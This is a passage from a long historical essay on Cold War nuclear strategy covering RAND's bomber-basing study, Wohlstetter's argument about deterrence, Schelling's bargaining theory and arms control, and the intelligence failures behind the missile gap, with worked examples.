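The recommended defences did not last long, but the reasoning about retaliation outlasted them. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with almost no warning, and that the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade.

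In 1946 Brodie had said that a retaliatory force must be able to survive the enemy's first blow. The base study found that the actual American force might not. In a 1956 report, RAND argued that if SAC is large but unprotected, a Soviet leader can win if, and only if, he strikes first, so a crisis gives him a reason to attack. Buying more bombers does not fix this, since the enemy worries only about those that would survive. RAND also argued that both countries could protect their forces, and that protecting the American one was the most important element of stability. On this view, a country has to build and pay for deterrence even after it has the hydrogen bomb.

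Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, put the argument to the public. The journal *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959. Many people then assumed that because both sides had hydrogen bombs, neither would dare to start a war. Wohlstetter replied that a force able to strike second has to clear six hurdles. It must:

1. operate steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without disastrous accidents or false alarms;
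2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
5. get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
6. destroy its targets even if the enemy has sheltered, dispersed or evacuated them.

A force has to clear all six, so the pass rates multiply. The following example uses invented rates for a country with 1,000 weapons. The survival rate is at the better end of the base study's estimates for SAC's home bases without adequate warning.

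| Hurdle | Share that passes | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for use in peacetime | 80% | 800 |
| Survive the attack | 25% | 200 |
| Receive the order | 90% | 180 |
| Reach enemy territory | 80% | 144 |
| Get through the defences | 60% | 86 |
| Destroy the target | 70% | 60 |

Only the survival rate looks disastrous, but together the rates reduce 1,000 weapons to 60 that do their job. In this example, doubling the force to 2,000 at the same rates raises that number to about 121. If the country keeps the original 1,000 and warning raises their survival rate from 25 to 80 per cent, about 194 do their job.

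In practice, the pass rates also affect one another. Two hundred surviving aircraft that take off in scattered groups will find it harder to overwhelm the defences than 800 in a planned attack. If only 30 per cent of them get through instead of 60, the country is left with 30 successful weapons. The base study had found the same effect when it held the budget fixed. But 30 hydrogen bombs on 30 cities would be one of the worst disasters in history, and that prospect might be enough to deter a cautious government. The arithmetic can estimate how many weapons would arrive, but deciding how many are needed to deter a particular government takes political judgment.

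Wohlstetter wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that guaranteeing a second strike was neither automatic nor easy. The magazine was friendly to the service he was criticising, but *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, its commentary on his article, agreed with his basic point that deterrence depends on what would be left after an attack, though it called for overwhelming American strength.

### What the Air Force did with the advice

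RAND issued a summary of the base study in March 1953, and its researchers briefed the Air Staff and several commands on it. By September an Air Staff committee had produced its own analysis of the work. Early in 1954 the Air Force began moving away from its plan to send all the medium bombers overseas. The full report came out that April, after the change had begun.

Prasad and Schneider tell a more dramatic story, in which LeMay, who by then commanded SAC, resisted the findings because he feared losing control of some of his bombers to the rest of the Air Force. They say Wohlstetter went around him to Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who accepted the recommendations in full. LeMay may well have resisted, but some of the details are wrong or doubtful. Twining was running the Air Force when it considered the study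 in 1953 and did not become chairman of the Joint Chiefs until 1957.

"In full" is also too strong, since in April 1954 the authors claimed only that recent programmes had adopted the refuelling idea for some medium-bomber wings. Two years later RAND found that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent a large American retaliation. The warning system had big gaps, and SAC reacted too slowly even to evacuate. The 1956 report proposed about fifty more measures, costing roughly 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Part of the trouble was new, since the Soviet Union had tested much larger bombs and started producing better long-range bombers. But the base study had already recommended ways to reduce the problem of slow evacuation. By 1958 Wohlstetter's frustration with the Air Force had helped push him to publish.

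Some historians doubt that RAND had much to do with the change, and say that SAC was already altering its basing for its own reasons. The base study contains good evidence for this view. The Air Force already planned to keep its heavy bombers at home and send them through overseas bases for fuel, which is close to what Wohlstetter and his colleagues recommended for the B-47s. It also wanted bombers that could attack from the United States, and kept most of the force at home in peacetime partly because forward bases were exposed. Wohlstetter and his colleagues attributed the revision of the old plan to the growing Soviet stockpile, without claiming credit for it, and thought that the Air Force could adopt their system more easily than finish its own.

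However, there was more than one way to fight from home. The obvious way was to buy tankers, which the study showed would cost between 1.7 and 1.9 times as much as refuelling on the ground. The timing also fits RAND's account, since the plans changed within months of the briefings and the Air Staff's review. But this is weak evidence, because the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, which would have worried SAC even without RAND's study. RAND most likely sped up a change that had other causes and steered it towards a cheaper and safer form. How far the civilians altered SAC's plans for fighting a war is a separate question.

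### The fail-safe story

People often also credit the base study with the *fail-safe* procedure, which was meant to stop a false alarm from starting a war. The procedure came from RAND's later work on SAC and is usually traced to the 1956 report, which called for changes in how the Air Force decided to alert and evacuate the bombers.

Under the 1954 proposals a false alarm would have been fairly harmless, because bombers that took off on a warning would only get clear of their bases, not begin an attack. Radar data would trigger the evacuation automatically, at a threshold low enough to send the crews up two or three times a year for practice. A false alarm is more dangerous when bombers set off towards the Soviet Union before anyone is sure that an attack is real. Under fail-safe, which SAC later called *positive control*, they fly to an agreed point and turn back unless they receive a definite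 order to continue, so they also return if the radio fails.

Prasad and Schneider describe fail-safe as a series of checkpoints at which crews had to receive confirmation. They say it proved its worth in 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of a Soviet strike, but SAC's bombers didn't take off, so the procedure wasn't used. They also suggest that it would have stopped a retaliatory attack ordered by mistake, but fail-safe stops only bombers that have no order to attack. It also did nothing about ballistic missiles, which nobody could recall after launch.

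### What the officers had not put together

Officers knew that atomic bombs could destroy parked aircraft. They had an evacuation plan and intended to spend more than $3 billion on fighters and anti-aircraft units, mainly to defend the overseas bases. But they had not calculated how much of the bomber force would be left for the attack, given the bombers' range, the cost of tankers, the Soviet defences and the losses on the ground.

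A different part of the service handled each of these matters, and people who did their own jobs sensibly could together produce a bad result. Air Force building rules called for warehouses near repair shops and short walking distances. Crews parked aircraft close together to save on concrete. This made sense on an ordinary airfield, but it made it easy for one atomic bomb to destroy nearly everything on the base. Overseas bases that did spread things out did so to limit damage from conventional bombs.

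Warning posed a similar problem. Air Defense Command had to be fairly sure of an attack before it declared a full alert, because an alert would disrupt civilian life across the country. SAC needed to act sooner, and a mistaken evacuation would waste only a few hours' flying. The study therefore proposed giving SAC its own, lower threshold. Reaching this conclusion took no advanced mathematics, but someone had to consider both commands together.

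RAND's researchers were well placed to study the vulnerability of bomber bases. They had no command or building programme to protect, and they could change the question without disobeying anyone. They also had nearly three years between the first questions and the final report. Economics may have helped, because it trains people to ask what a choice costs the whole system, although Wohlstetter was a logician. As outsiders, the researchers also needed inside information and help. They had secret data on bombs, aircraft and Soviet forces, and they thanked officers on the Air Staff and at SAC for their help. They drew on RAND's earlier work on air defence, and a separate RAND team confirmed their finding that the American bases were vulnerable.

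The Air Staff could check the study itself. One of its own committees went through it, and officers who disliked the conclusion could dispute figures such as the range of a bomber or the cost of a tanker.

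## The case for outsiders: bargaining theory and arms control

The base study dealt with how a retaliatory force could survive an attack. It left open how a threat to use that force might influence the Soviet government, and how two governments that both wanted peace could still end up at war. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known answers to both questions.

### Conflict as bargaining

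*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats most conflicts as bargaining, in which what each side gets depends on what the other decides to do. In a strike, the union and the employer disagree about wages, but neither wants the firm to go bankrupt, and the union may do best by threatening a strike that never happens. Two nuclear powers are in a similar position, since each would rather give something up than fight a war that ruins both. Game theorists call this a *variable-sum* game because both players can lose at once, unlike in a *constant-sum* game such as chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

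Schelling thought this point was obvious, but John Strachey, a former British minister who was writing a book on disarmament, told him he had not understood it until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*. Strachey had known that enemies could have interests in common, but had assumed that these interests were separate from whatever the enemies were fighting about.

Schelling argued that military officers' main job was to apply force, whereas deterrence means threatening force so effectively that nobody has to use it. Officers might be good at deterrence too, but their training didn't guarantee it and their duties left little time to study it. Economic officials could draw on a large body of university research, while the military services had almost no academic counterpart. Schelling also found the civilians' theory of deterrence vague and slow to develop, and thought the scientific literature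 on it did not begin to compare with the literature on smog.

### Winning by giving up choices

One of Schelling's main ideas was that a bargainer can gain by making it impossible, or very harmful to himself, to back down. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

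The tactic can go wrong if both people use it. If the seller has also bet that he won't accept less than $19,000, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred $17,500 to nothing. If two nuclear powers commit themselves to incompatible demands in the same way, the result could be a war.

American troops in Europe were a commitment of this kind. Strategists called them a "trip wire", because a Soviet invasion would draw the United States into war whether or not it still wanted to fight. But the troops did not solve the problem Kissinger had raised, that a threat of all-out nuclear war was hard to believe.

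Schelling answered that a government could threaten a *risk* of all-out war, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". In a crisis, forces go on alert, people misread warnings, and fighting can spread in ways that neither government planned. An aggressor who doubts that the other side would choose all-out war still has to worry about stumbling into one. If the threat fails, the country that made it is also better off than if it had promised certain war. In Schelling's example the risk is one in twenty, so the country would probably escape. But ten such crises would carry about a 40 per cent chance of all-out war.

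President Kennedy read a paper by Schelling along these lines in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should choose targets for the message that striking them would send to Soviet leaders, not for their military value. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*.

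Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official during the crisis, later called this "a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. Sooner or later someone would decide that sending messages was pointless and launch a full first strike. Nitze blamed academics, who in his view prized "novel ideas, not wisdom". Kennedy never had to test the idea over Berlin, but officials later tried a non-nuclear version of bargaining by force in Vietnam.

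### A game played for pennies

RAND supported research on game theory partly because it might apply to nuclear war, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In January 1950 two of its mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game later called the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by accusing the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they accuse each other.

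Flood and Dresher had two people play 100 rounds of a game with this structure. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in cents:

| | Column chooses 1 | Column chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses 1** | Row −1, Column 2 | Row ½, Column 1 |
| **Row chooses 2** | Row 0, Column ½ | Row 1, Column −1 |

Row always earns more in a round by choosing 2, and Column by choosing 1. If both did this for all 100 rounds, Row would earn nothing and Column 50 cents. If both did the opposite, Row would earn 50 cents and Column a dollar. In the experiment they earned 40 and 65 cents, so they cooperated often, but far from always.

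Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the theory of John Nash, a young mathematician who had defined an *equilibrium* as a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash objected that the 100 rounds were one long game, because each player could reward or punish the other in later rounds. He said that to test his theory properly, they should have kept changing the pairs and hidden the earlier choices.

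Nash's objection is hopeful for nuclear rivals, who also deal with each other repeatedly. If one side breaks an arms agreement, the other can respond next year. But a surprise attack that destroys the victim's forces ends the game, so the threat of punishment in later rounds cannot deter it. To deter such an attack, each side needs weapons that would survive it and could be used to retaliate.

### When both sides want peace

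Schelling studied a case that ought to be easier than the prisoner's dilemma, because both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. He first wrote it up for RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other will, or that the other fears being shot.

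The following game, with invented numbers, shows when this fear is enough to cause an attack. Both countries have the same payoffs. In the first version, a first strike can destroy most of the other side's weapons. In the second, both have secure second-strike forces, so an attacker would suffer heavy retaliation.

| What happens | Payoff with vulnerable forces | Payoff with secure forces |
|---|---|---|
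| Both wait | 10 | 10 |
| You strike a rival who waits | 5 | −15 |
| You wait and the rival strikes | −20 | −20 |
| Both strike | −10 | −18 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival strikes. With vulnerable forces, the average payoffs are:

- Waiting: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*
- Striking: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*

Waiting is better than striking only if *p*, the chance of attack, is below 1/3. A government that puts *p* at 40 per cent should strike, even though it would much rather have peace. If its rival can follow this reasoning, the rival should strike too, because losing 10 is better than losing 20. Both then lose 10, when peace would have given each of them 10.

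With secure forces, waiting is still worth 10 − 30*p*, but striking is now worth −15(1 − *p*) − 18*p*, or −15 − 3*p*. Waiting is better as long as *p* is below 25/27, or about 0.93. So even a government that thinks an attack is 90 percent likely does better to wait.

The threshold depends on how much a government would lose from each of two mistakes. If its forces are vulnerable, it loses 5 points by striking a rival who would have waited and 10 by waiting for a rival who strikes. If its forces are secure, it loses 25 points from the first mistake and only 2 from the second, so it can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

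Schelling had expected the two sides' fears to feed on each other gradually, but found that in a game like this they don't. Suppose both countries know that each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by accident or out of madness. That is below 1/3, so each decides to wait, knows the other will too, and has nothing to fear beyond the original 20 per cent. If the chance is 40 per cent for even one of them, both strike, and the danger jumps from the original risk to certainty.

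Schelling did get a gradual spiral when he assumed that fear makes people more likely to shoot, without any calculation on their part. If each country's chance of attacking is 10 per cent plus half of the other's chance, both settle at 20 per cent. If they add eight-tenths instead of half, both settle at 50 per cent. Schelling had trained in Keynesian economics, and this part of the theory owes more to that training than to game theory. He called the effect a "multiplier", which is a Keynesian term.

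His analysis also implied that a country could make itself safer by giving up some of its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by helping its enemy protect its weapons. Most governments would find this hard to accept. He compared it to two distrustful business partners who each need a padlock on their shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### From surprise attack to arms control

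Supporters of disarmament usually wanted fewer weapons, and especially fewer of those that would kill the most civilians. Schelling wanted to know whether a weapon gave either side a reason to strike first. A missile too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city would be terrible to use, but if it was on a hidden submarine, its owner could safely wait. He thought the United States had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines, while hoping that nobody ever found one that worked.

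He also argued that a high limit on missiles might be safer than a low one. Suppose the United States needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each Soviet missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one American missile. If the United States has 200 missiles, the Soviet Union needs just over 200 to attack successfully. If it has 400, the Soviet Union needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Cheating on an agreement would therefore be much harder under a higher limit.

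Schelling warned that the example was greatly simplified, and within about fifteen years it was out of date. In it, each missile carried one warhead, but in the 1970s both countries deployed missiles with several. A force of 800 missiles with three warheads each has the 2,400 warheads the attack requires, so having equal, large numbers of missiles was no longer safe.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) wrote that thinking about arms control had changed widely "in the last year or so", and described the new subject as military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely or less violent. The essay appeared in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, along with contributions from Kahn, Kissinger, Teller and the economist Kenneth Boulding. The contributors disagreed about a great deal, so it would be wrong to credit the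 whole theory to Schelling or to RAND. Historians also disagree about whether Brodie, Wohlstetter or Schelling first had the idea of stable deterrence, and Schelling acknowledged a large debt to Wohlstetter.

That summer, researchers from Harvard and MIT held a long series of meetings on arms control in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, drew on them for a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) calls it the most important book on the subject. "We and the Soviets are to some extent trapped by our military technology," they wrote. They thought the two countries could make war less likely without first settling their political quarrel. Many members of the incoming Kennedy administration received copies within weeks of the inauguration.

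### The hotline and the ABM Treaty

People often trace two later agreements to this work. The first is the hotline, the direct communication link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling had already discussed a Soviet warning that meteors on a radar screen could lead each side to launch its bombers, notice the other's, and conclude that a real attack was under way. He asked how either government could prove in time that it wasn't attacking.

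But the evidence that his theory produced the hotline is thin. According to the Stanley Center (2020), a policy organisation, people had proposed a link without success as early as 1958, and both governments took it up after struggling to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The hotline also did only part of what Schelling had asked for. It let leaders talk, but he had argued that words would often not be enough and that each side would need a way to check where the other's forces were.

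His ideas have a stronger connection to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to severely limit defences against long-range missiles. These limits follow from the theory, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that a victim had left after a first strike. In the invented game, a good enough defence would raise the payoff for striking a waiting rival from −15 back towards 5, and the payoff for a mutual strike from −18 back towards −10. The threshold would then fall from 0.93 towards 1/3.

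Cameron, a historian of American missile defence, says that the treaty and the agreement on offensive missiles signed with it fitted Schelling's vision well. But governments can sign a treaty that fits a theory without being persuaded by the theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it appealed to people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. President Nixon also wanted a deal before the 1972 election.

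Schelling's own statements don't settle how much he influenced policy. In 1970 The Harvard Crimson reported his view that the United States might have built a missile defence years earlier "except that something got into Secretary McNamara". He counted this among the good effects of Harvard's work on arms control. But Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* says he later claimed that his theories had never directly influenced American Cold War policy. Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, a Harvard tribute after his death, says that his influence on the theory and practice of arms control "cannot be overstated", though such praise is common in tributes.

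Powerful people, including Kennedy, read Schelling's work, and a magazine for Air Force readers reprinted *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, his article on accidental war. His theory also gave officials a clear reason to leave cities undefended, which would have been very hard to justify without one. But nobody can show that without him there would have been no treaty, or a worse one. The case for his influence on arms control is therefore weaker than the case for RAND's influence on bomber bases, where the Air Force changed its plans within months of the briefings.

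### What the payoffs leave out

The invented game's results depend almost entirely on the numbers someone puts into it, a weakness that critics of the real models noticed early on. In the game, both governments value peace at 10 and a successful surprise attack at 5. If a government values the attack at 12 and its rival's forces are vulnerable, it should strike whatever the rival does. If both governments are in that position, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst can't use mathematics to work out which number describes the Soviet leadership. That judgment requires knowledge of Soviet politics, and an economist may be no better at it than anyone else.

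Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and game theorist at the University of Michigan, made a broader version of this complaint in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He argued that strategists had to assign values to outcomes such as the death of a city, and probabilities to events that had never happened. He said these were moral choices, but the calculations made them look technical. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued that theorists of deterrence had built contestable political beliefs, especially about Soviet aims, into work they presented as neutral analysis.

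RAND's own history offers some support for this. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) found that researchers there rarely discussed ethics and almost entirely avoided moral language. It adds that moral judgments surfaced in the 1950s when staff acted out international crises in political games, and that many of these people had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War. They evidently had moral views but seldom included them in their analysis, where readers could have argued with them.

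Wohlstetter answered the critics in "Sin and Games in America" (1964), published before Green's book. He said they had misunderstood what strategists did. He argued that formal game theory had played little part in the main policy studies, and that it did not assume enemies had no interests in common. He also said it was not sinful to think carefully about what an opponent might do.

He was right that his own base study did not involve solving a formal game, but this doesn't answer the complaint about hidden assumptions, which applies to any model. The better defence is that its authors stated their main assumptions and reran the figures with different ones. Schelling's theory is harder to defend in this way, because nobody can measure how much a government values peace or how much risk it will accept.

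Some of the critics used mathematics themselves. Rapoport was one of the best-known game theorists of his time. Tomas Rangil (2006) studied the scholars around Boulding and the psychologist Herbert Kelman at Michigan in the 1950s, a group another historian had nicknamed the "peacenik's Rand". Economists and mathematicians who used similar tools could still disagree about nuclear policy, so an official could not have learned what to do simply by asking people with the right training.

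*Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) notes that the Nobel committee later honoured Schelling as a pioneer in applying game theory to international relations. But in 1960 Schelling thought that game theory had mainly helped people state problems clearly, and that it was too abstract to offer much insight into deterrence. RAND researchers have recently built game models of the race for advanced AI, but writing for officials during the Cold War seldom contained such mathematics. In 1980 Schelling recalled that an editor had made him remove a few two-by-two tables, like those above, from an article on arms control so as not to intimidate readers.

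## The case for caution: the missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans feared a surprise attack because they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more *intercontinental ballistic missiles* (ICBMs) than the United States. ICBMs can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another in about half an hour, and Americans feared that the Soviets could use them to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast that 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs would be ready to launch by the middle of 1961. Later analysis put the true number at four. RAND's civilians shared the fear behind this "missile gap" and helped make it respectable, so it is the obvious example for anyone who thinks the history warns against outsiders.

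### From bombers to missiles

The fear began with aircraft in July 1955, when American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers, a new type that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence officers assumed the Soviet Union had built about twice that many, and used the factory's floor space to work out how fast it could make more. The official estimate of 1956 allowed for 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

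In the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, this episode, which people cite against outsiders, began with outsiders correcting the professionals. CIA economists who had never paid much attention to aircraft were the first to see the mistake. They noticed in photographs that the bombers' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. Kaplan tells the story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), and his chapter also appears in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird.

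The economists won the argument only when a new threat replaced the old one. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to an official estimate in November, the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States then planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

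Kaplan says that Air Force intelligence had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a draft talking paper from 1968, is less critical of the estimators. It says their work contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, because the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights had also impressed politicians and the public.

### The Gaither Report and RAND's part

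Five days before the November estimate, the National Security Council received a report from a panel under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped set up RAND as an independent corporation and chaired its board. The Council had wanted advice on fallout shelters and civil defence, but the panel also considered whether the United States could still deter an attack. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report, more than ninety people took part, counting advisers and staff. Wohlstetter briefed the panel on SAC's vulnerability, and Nitze drafted much of the text.

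*Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither Report, warned that by 1959 the Strategic Air Command might be "almost completely vulnerable under present programs" to a Soviet missile attack. It recommended keeping bombers on an alert of 7 to 22 minutes and spending an extra $19 billion on weapons and $25 billion on civil defence over five years. President Eisenhower rejected the large shelter programme, but the report's main points reached the newspapers. In 1976 Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production ranked it with Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* for its influence on American strategic thinking.

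The panel's date was early even by the intelligence estimates of the time. The 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (State Department text), predicted that the Soviet Union would have its first ten prototype ICBMs sometime in 1959.

RAND's strategists thought simply comparing numbers of missiles was crude. According to Kaplan, they preferred to speak of a "deterrence gap", since even a modest Soviet force might be able to destroy SAC's bombers on their bases. But how many bombers survive an attack depends on how many missiles arrive, and RAND estimated that from the same intelligence as everyone else.

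RAND's information soon got worse. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving the national estimates to contractors, and RAND's analysts received figures only from the Air Force, along with some even higher ones from SAC. They tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, which seemed a generous allowance for error. Kaplan says they had no way of knowing that some agencies were predicting only 50.

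### Forecasts and actual launchers

The agencies eventually counted launchers, because a missile can't be fired without one. The table gives their successive estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have, or did have, in mid-1961. The last row gives their estimate for that September.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
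| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

The true number was 4, according to later analysis of the whole Soviet programme cited by Bird and Bird. By mid-1963 it was 91. In August 1960 the CIA had expected 400 by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. By September 1961 most of the agencies expected 75 to 125 by that date, a range that included the actual figure, and the Air Force expected about 250.

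Kaplan dates the Army and Navy's low figure to February 1960. But in the text the State Department released as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the two services still expected about 140 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. They lowered their estimate to about 50 in August 1960. Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* at RAND in 1958, before anyone had offered the lower number, so he could not have overlooked it.

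Ellsberg gives a more dramatic version in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), which Haydn Belfield quotes at length in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). He writes that a secret 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four" ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones, a ten-to-one American lead. Belfield dates the discovery to 7 June 1961, but on that date most of the intelligence agencies were still estimating 50 to 100. In September they agreed on 10 to 25 launchers, with the Air Force dissenting. Neither estimate gives Ellsberg's figure of four, though it matches what analysts later worked out. Officials had reasons to doubt the gap in June, but we can't fairly expect them to have known before September that it didn't exist.

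The main change in between was photography. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960 and brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. By the summer of 1961, satellites had photographed enough of the country to show that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

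### Why the forecasts were wrong

Much of the confusion came from treating what the Soviet Union *could* do as what it *would* do. In 1958 analysts wrote that it had the capacity to deploy 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They explained in a footnote to the estimate that they had chosen these numbers "arbitrarily" to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and not to represent likely Soviet requirements or stockpiles. The caveat disappeared in public debate. When the Secretary of Defense said in January 1960 that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to do, senators demanded to know why the CIA had changed the basis of its estimates.

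After the switch to intentions, the estimate of 140 to 200 was still 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had seen the Soviet Union keep testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed the Soviets planned to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge and needed an enormous amount of support equipment, and crews couldn't keep it fuelled for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. The agencies had better evidence on bombers, because they could at least count tail numbers.

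The forecasts also depended on beliefs about Soviet aims. Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority", worked out how many missiles that would take, and expected it to build them. Most of the other agencies thought it wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if war seemed certain. By August 1960, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, those agencies admitted that estimates of how many missiles it would take to disable SAC varied too much to be a reliable guide to Soviet plans.

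That calculation resembles the one in RAND's base study. It is a sensible way to test a defence, because a planner can ask whether bombers would survive 120 bombs without believing that 120 bombs are coming. But it is a mistake to treat the attack in the test as a prediction.

Analysts also struggled to draw conclusions from their failure to find missiles. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts advising the CIA noted that the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM about 25 times, fewer than the 30 to 40 tests they had expected by then. A CIA analyst estimated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find such a workforce. A working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The Army's intelligence chief objected in 1960 that his colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed this negative evidence.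 When photographs showed no missiles, officers in SAC's intelligence branch said the Soviets were hiding them in barns and medieval monasteries.

Self-interest partly explains who believed what. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would own. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that built the Atlas, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was missing Soviet tests. But the Army and Navy, whose estimates came closest to the truth, were competing with the Air Force for money and had reason to prefer low numbers. The Navy's intelligence chief had also refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its estimate was still far too high. An official in 1960 would not have found the people who were right by looking at motives or past records.

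### Ellsberg's account of RAND

Ellsberg first went to RAND in the summer of 1958, at the height of the scare. He describes its researchers as obsessed with a single problem, how to deter a Soviet surprise attack within the next few years. He worked seventy-hour weeks reading secret studies. He and Alain Enthoven, another young economist, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect. The researchers all believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president did.

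The RAND strategists criticized one another bluntly. When Ellsberg, the youngest person in the room, ventured an opinion in his first session, Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong", and Ellsberg felt he had found a home. RAND's murder boards were similarly blunt. Such criticism can expose a bad inference, but it is much less likely to expose a bad number that everyone has taken from the same secret source.

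Ellsberg wrote, "My clearances had been my undoing." He thought that access to secrets had made him and his colleagues trust the estimates, and that it had some glamour because it marked them as people who knew what was really going on. Wives left the room after dinner so the men could talk. Critics without clearances could not argue with the figures, and insiders with doubts risked their careers by airing them.

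Ellsberg wrote this more than fifty years later, after turning against the work, and a convert may exaggerate how blind he once was. He also overstates the evidence when he says that the four missiles "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest. A government bent on conquest might still have waited for a missile that it could keep fuelled. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the State Department estimate that discredited the missile gap, still described Soviet leaders as wanting several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. The small number does show that they had not rushed to build a first-strike force when it would have been most useful, as many at RAND had feared they would.

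### Was the balance delicate?

Before the new estimates came in, the British physicist Patrick Blackett rejected RAND's premise that the nuclear balance was delicate. Blackett had won a Nobel Prize, fought as a naval officer in the First World War and led operations research in the Second. In "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking", published in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961, he argued that an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the other side's nuclear forces at almost the same moment. He thought no sane government would take that risk, because a few surviving bombers could still wreck the attacker's cities.

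Blackett also distrusted the method because nuclear strategists, unlike wartime operations researchers, had no battles against which to check their calculations.

An example with some invented numbers shows why he could be right and why the question was hard to settle. Suppose SAC has 50 bases and the Soviet Union fires three missiles at each, the number an Air Force panel had assumed in 1957. Suppose also that every missile that works destroys its target, and that missiles fail independently of one another.

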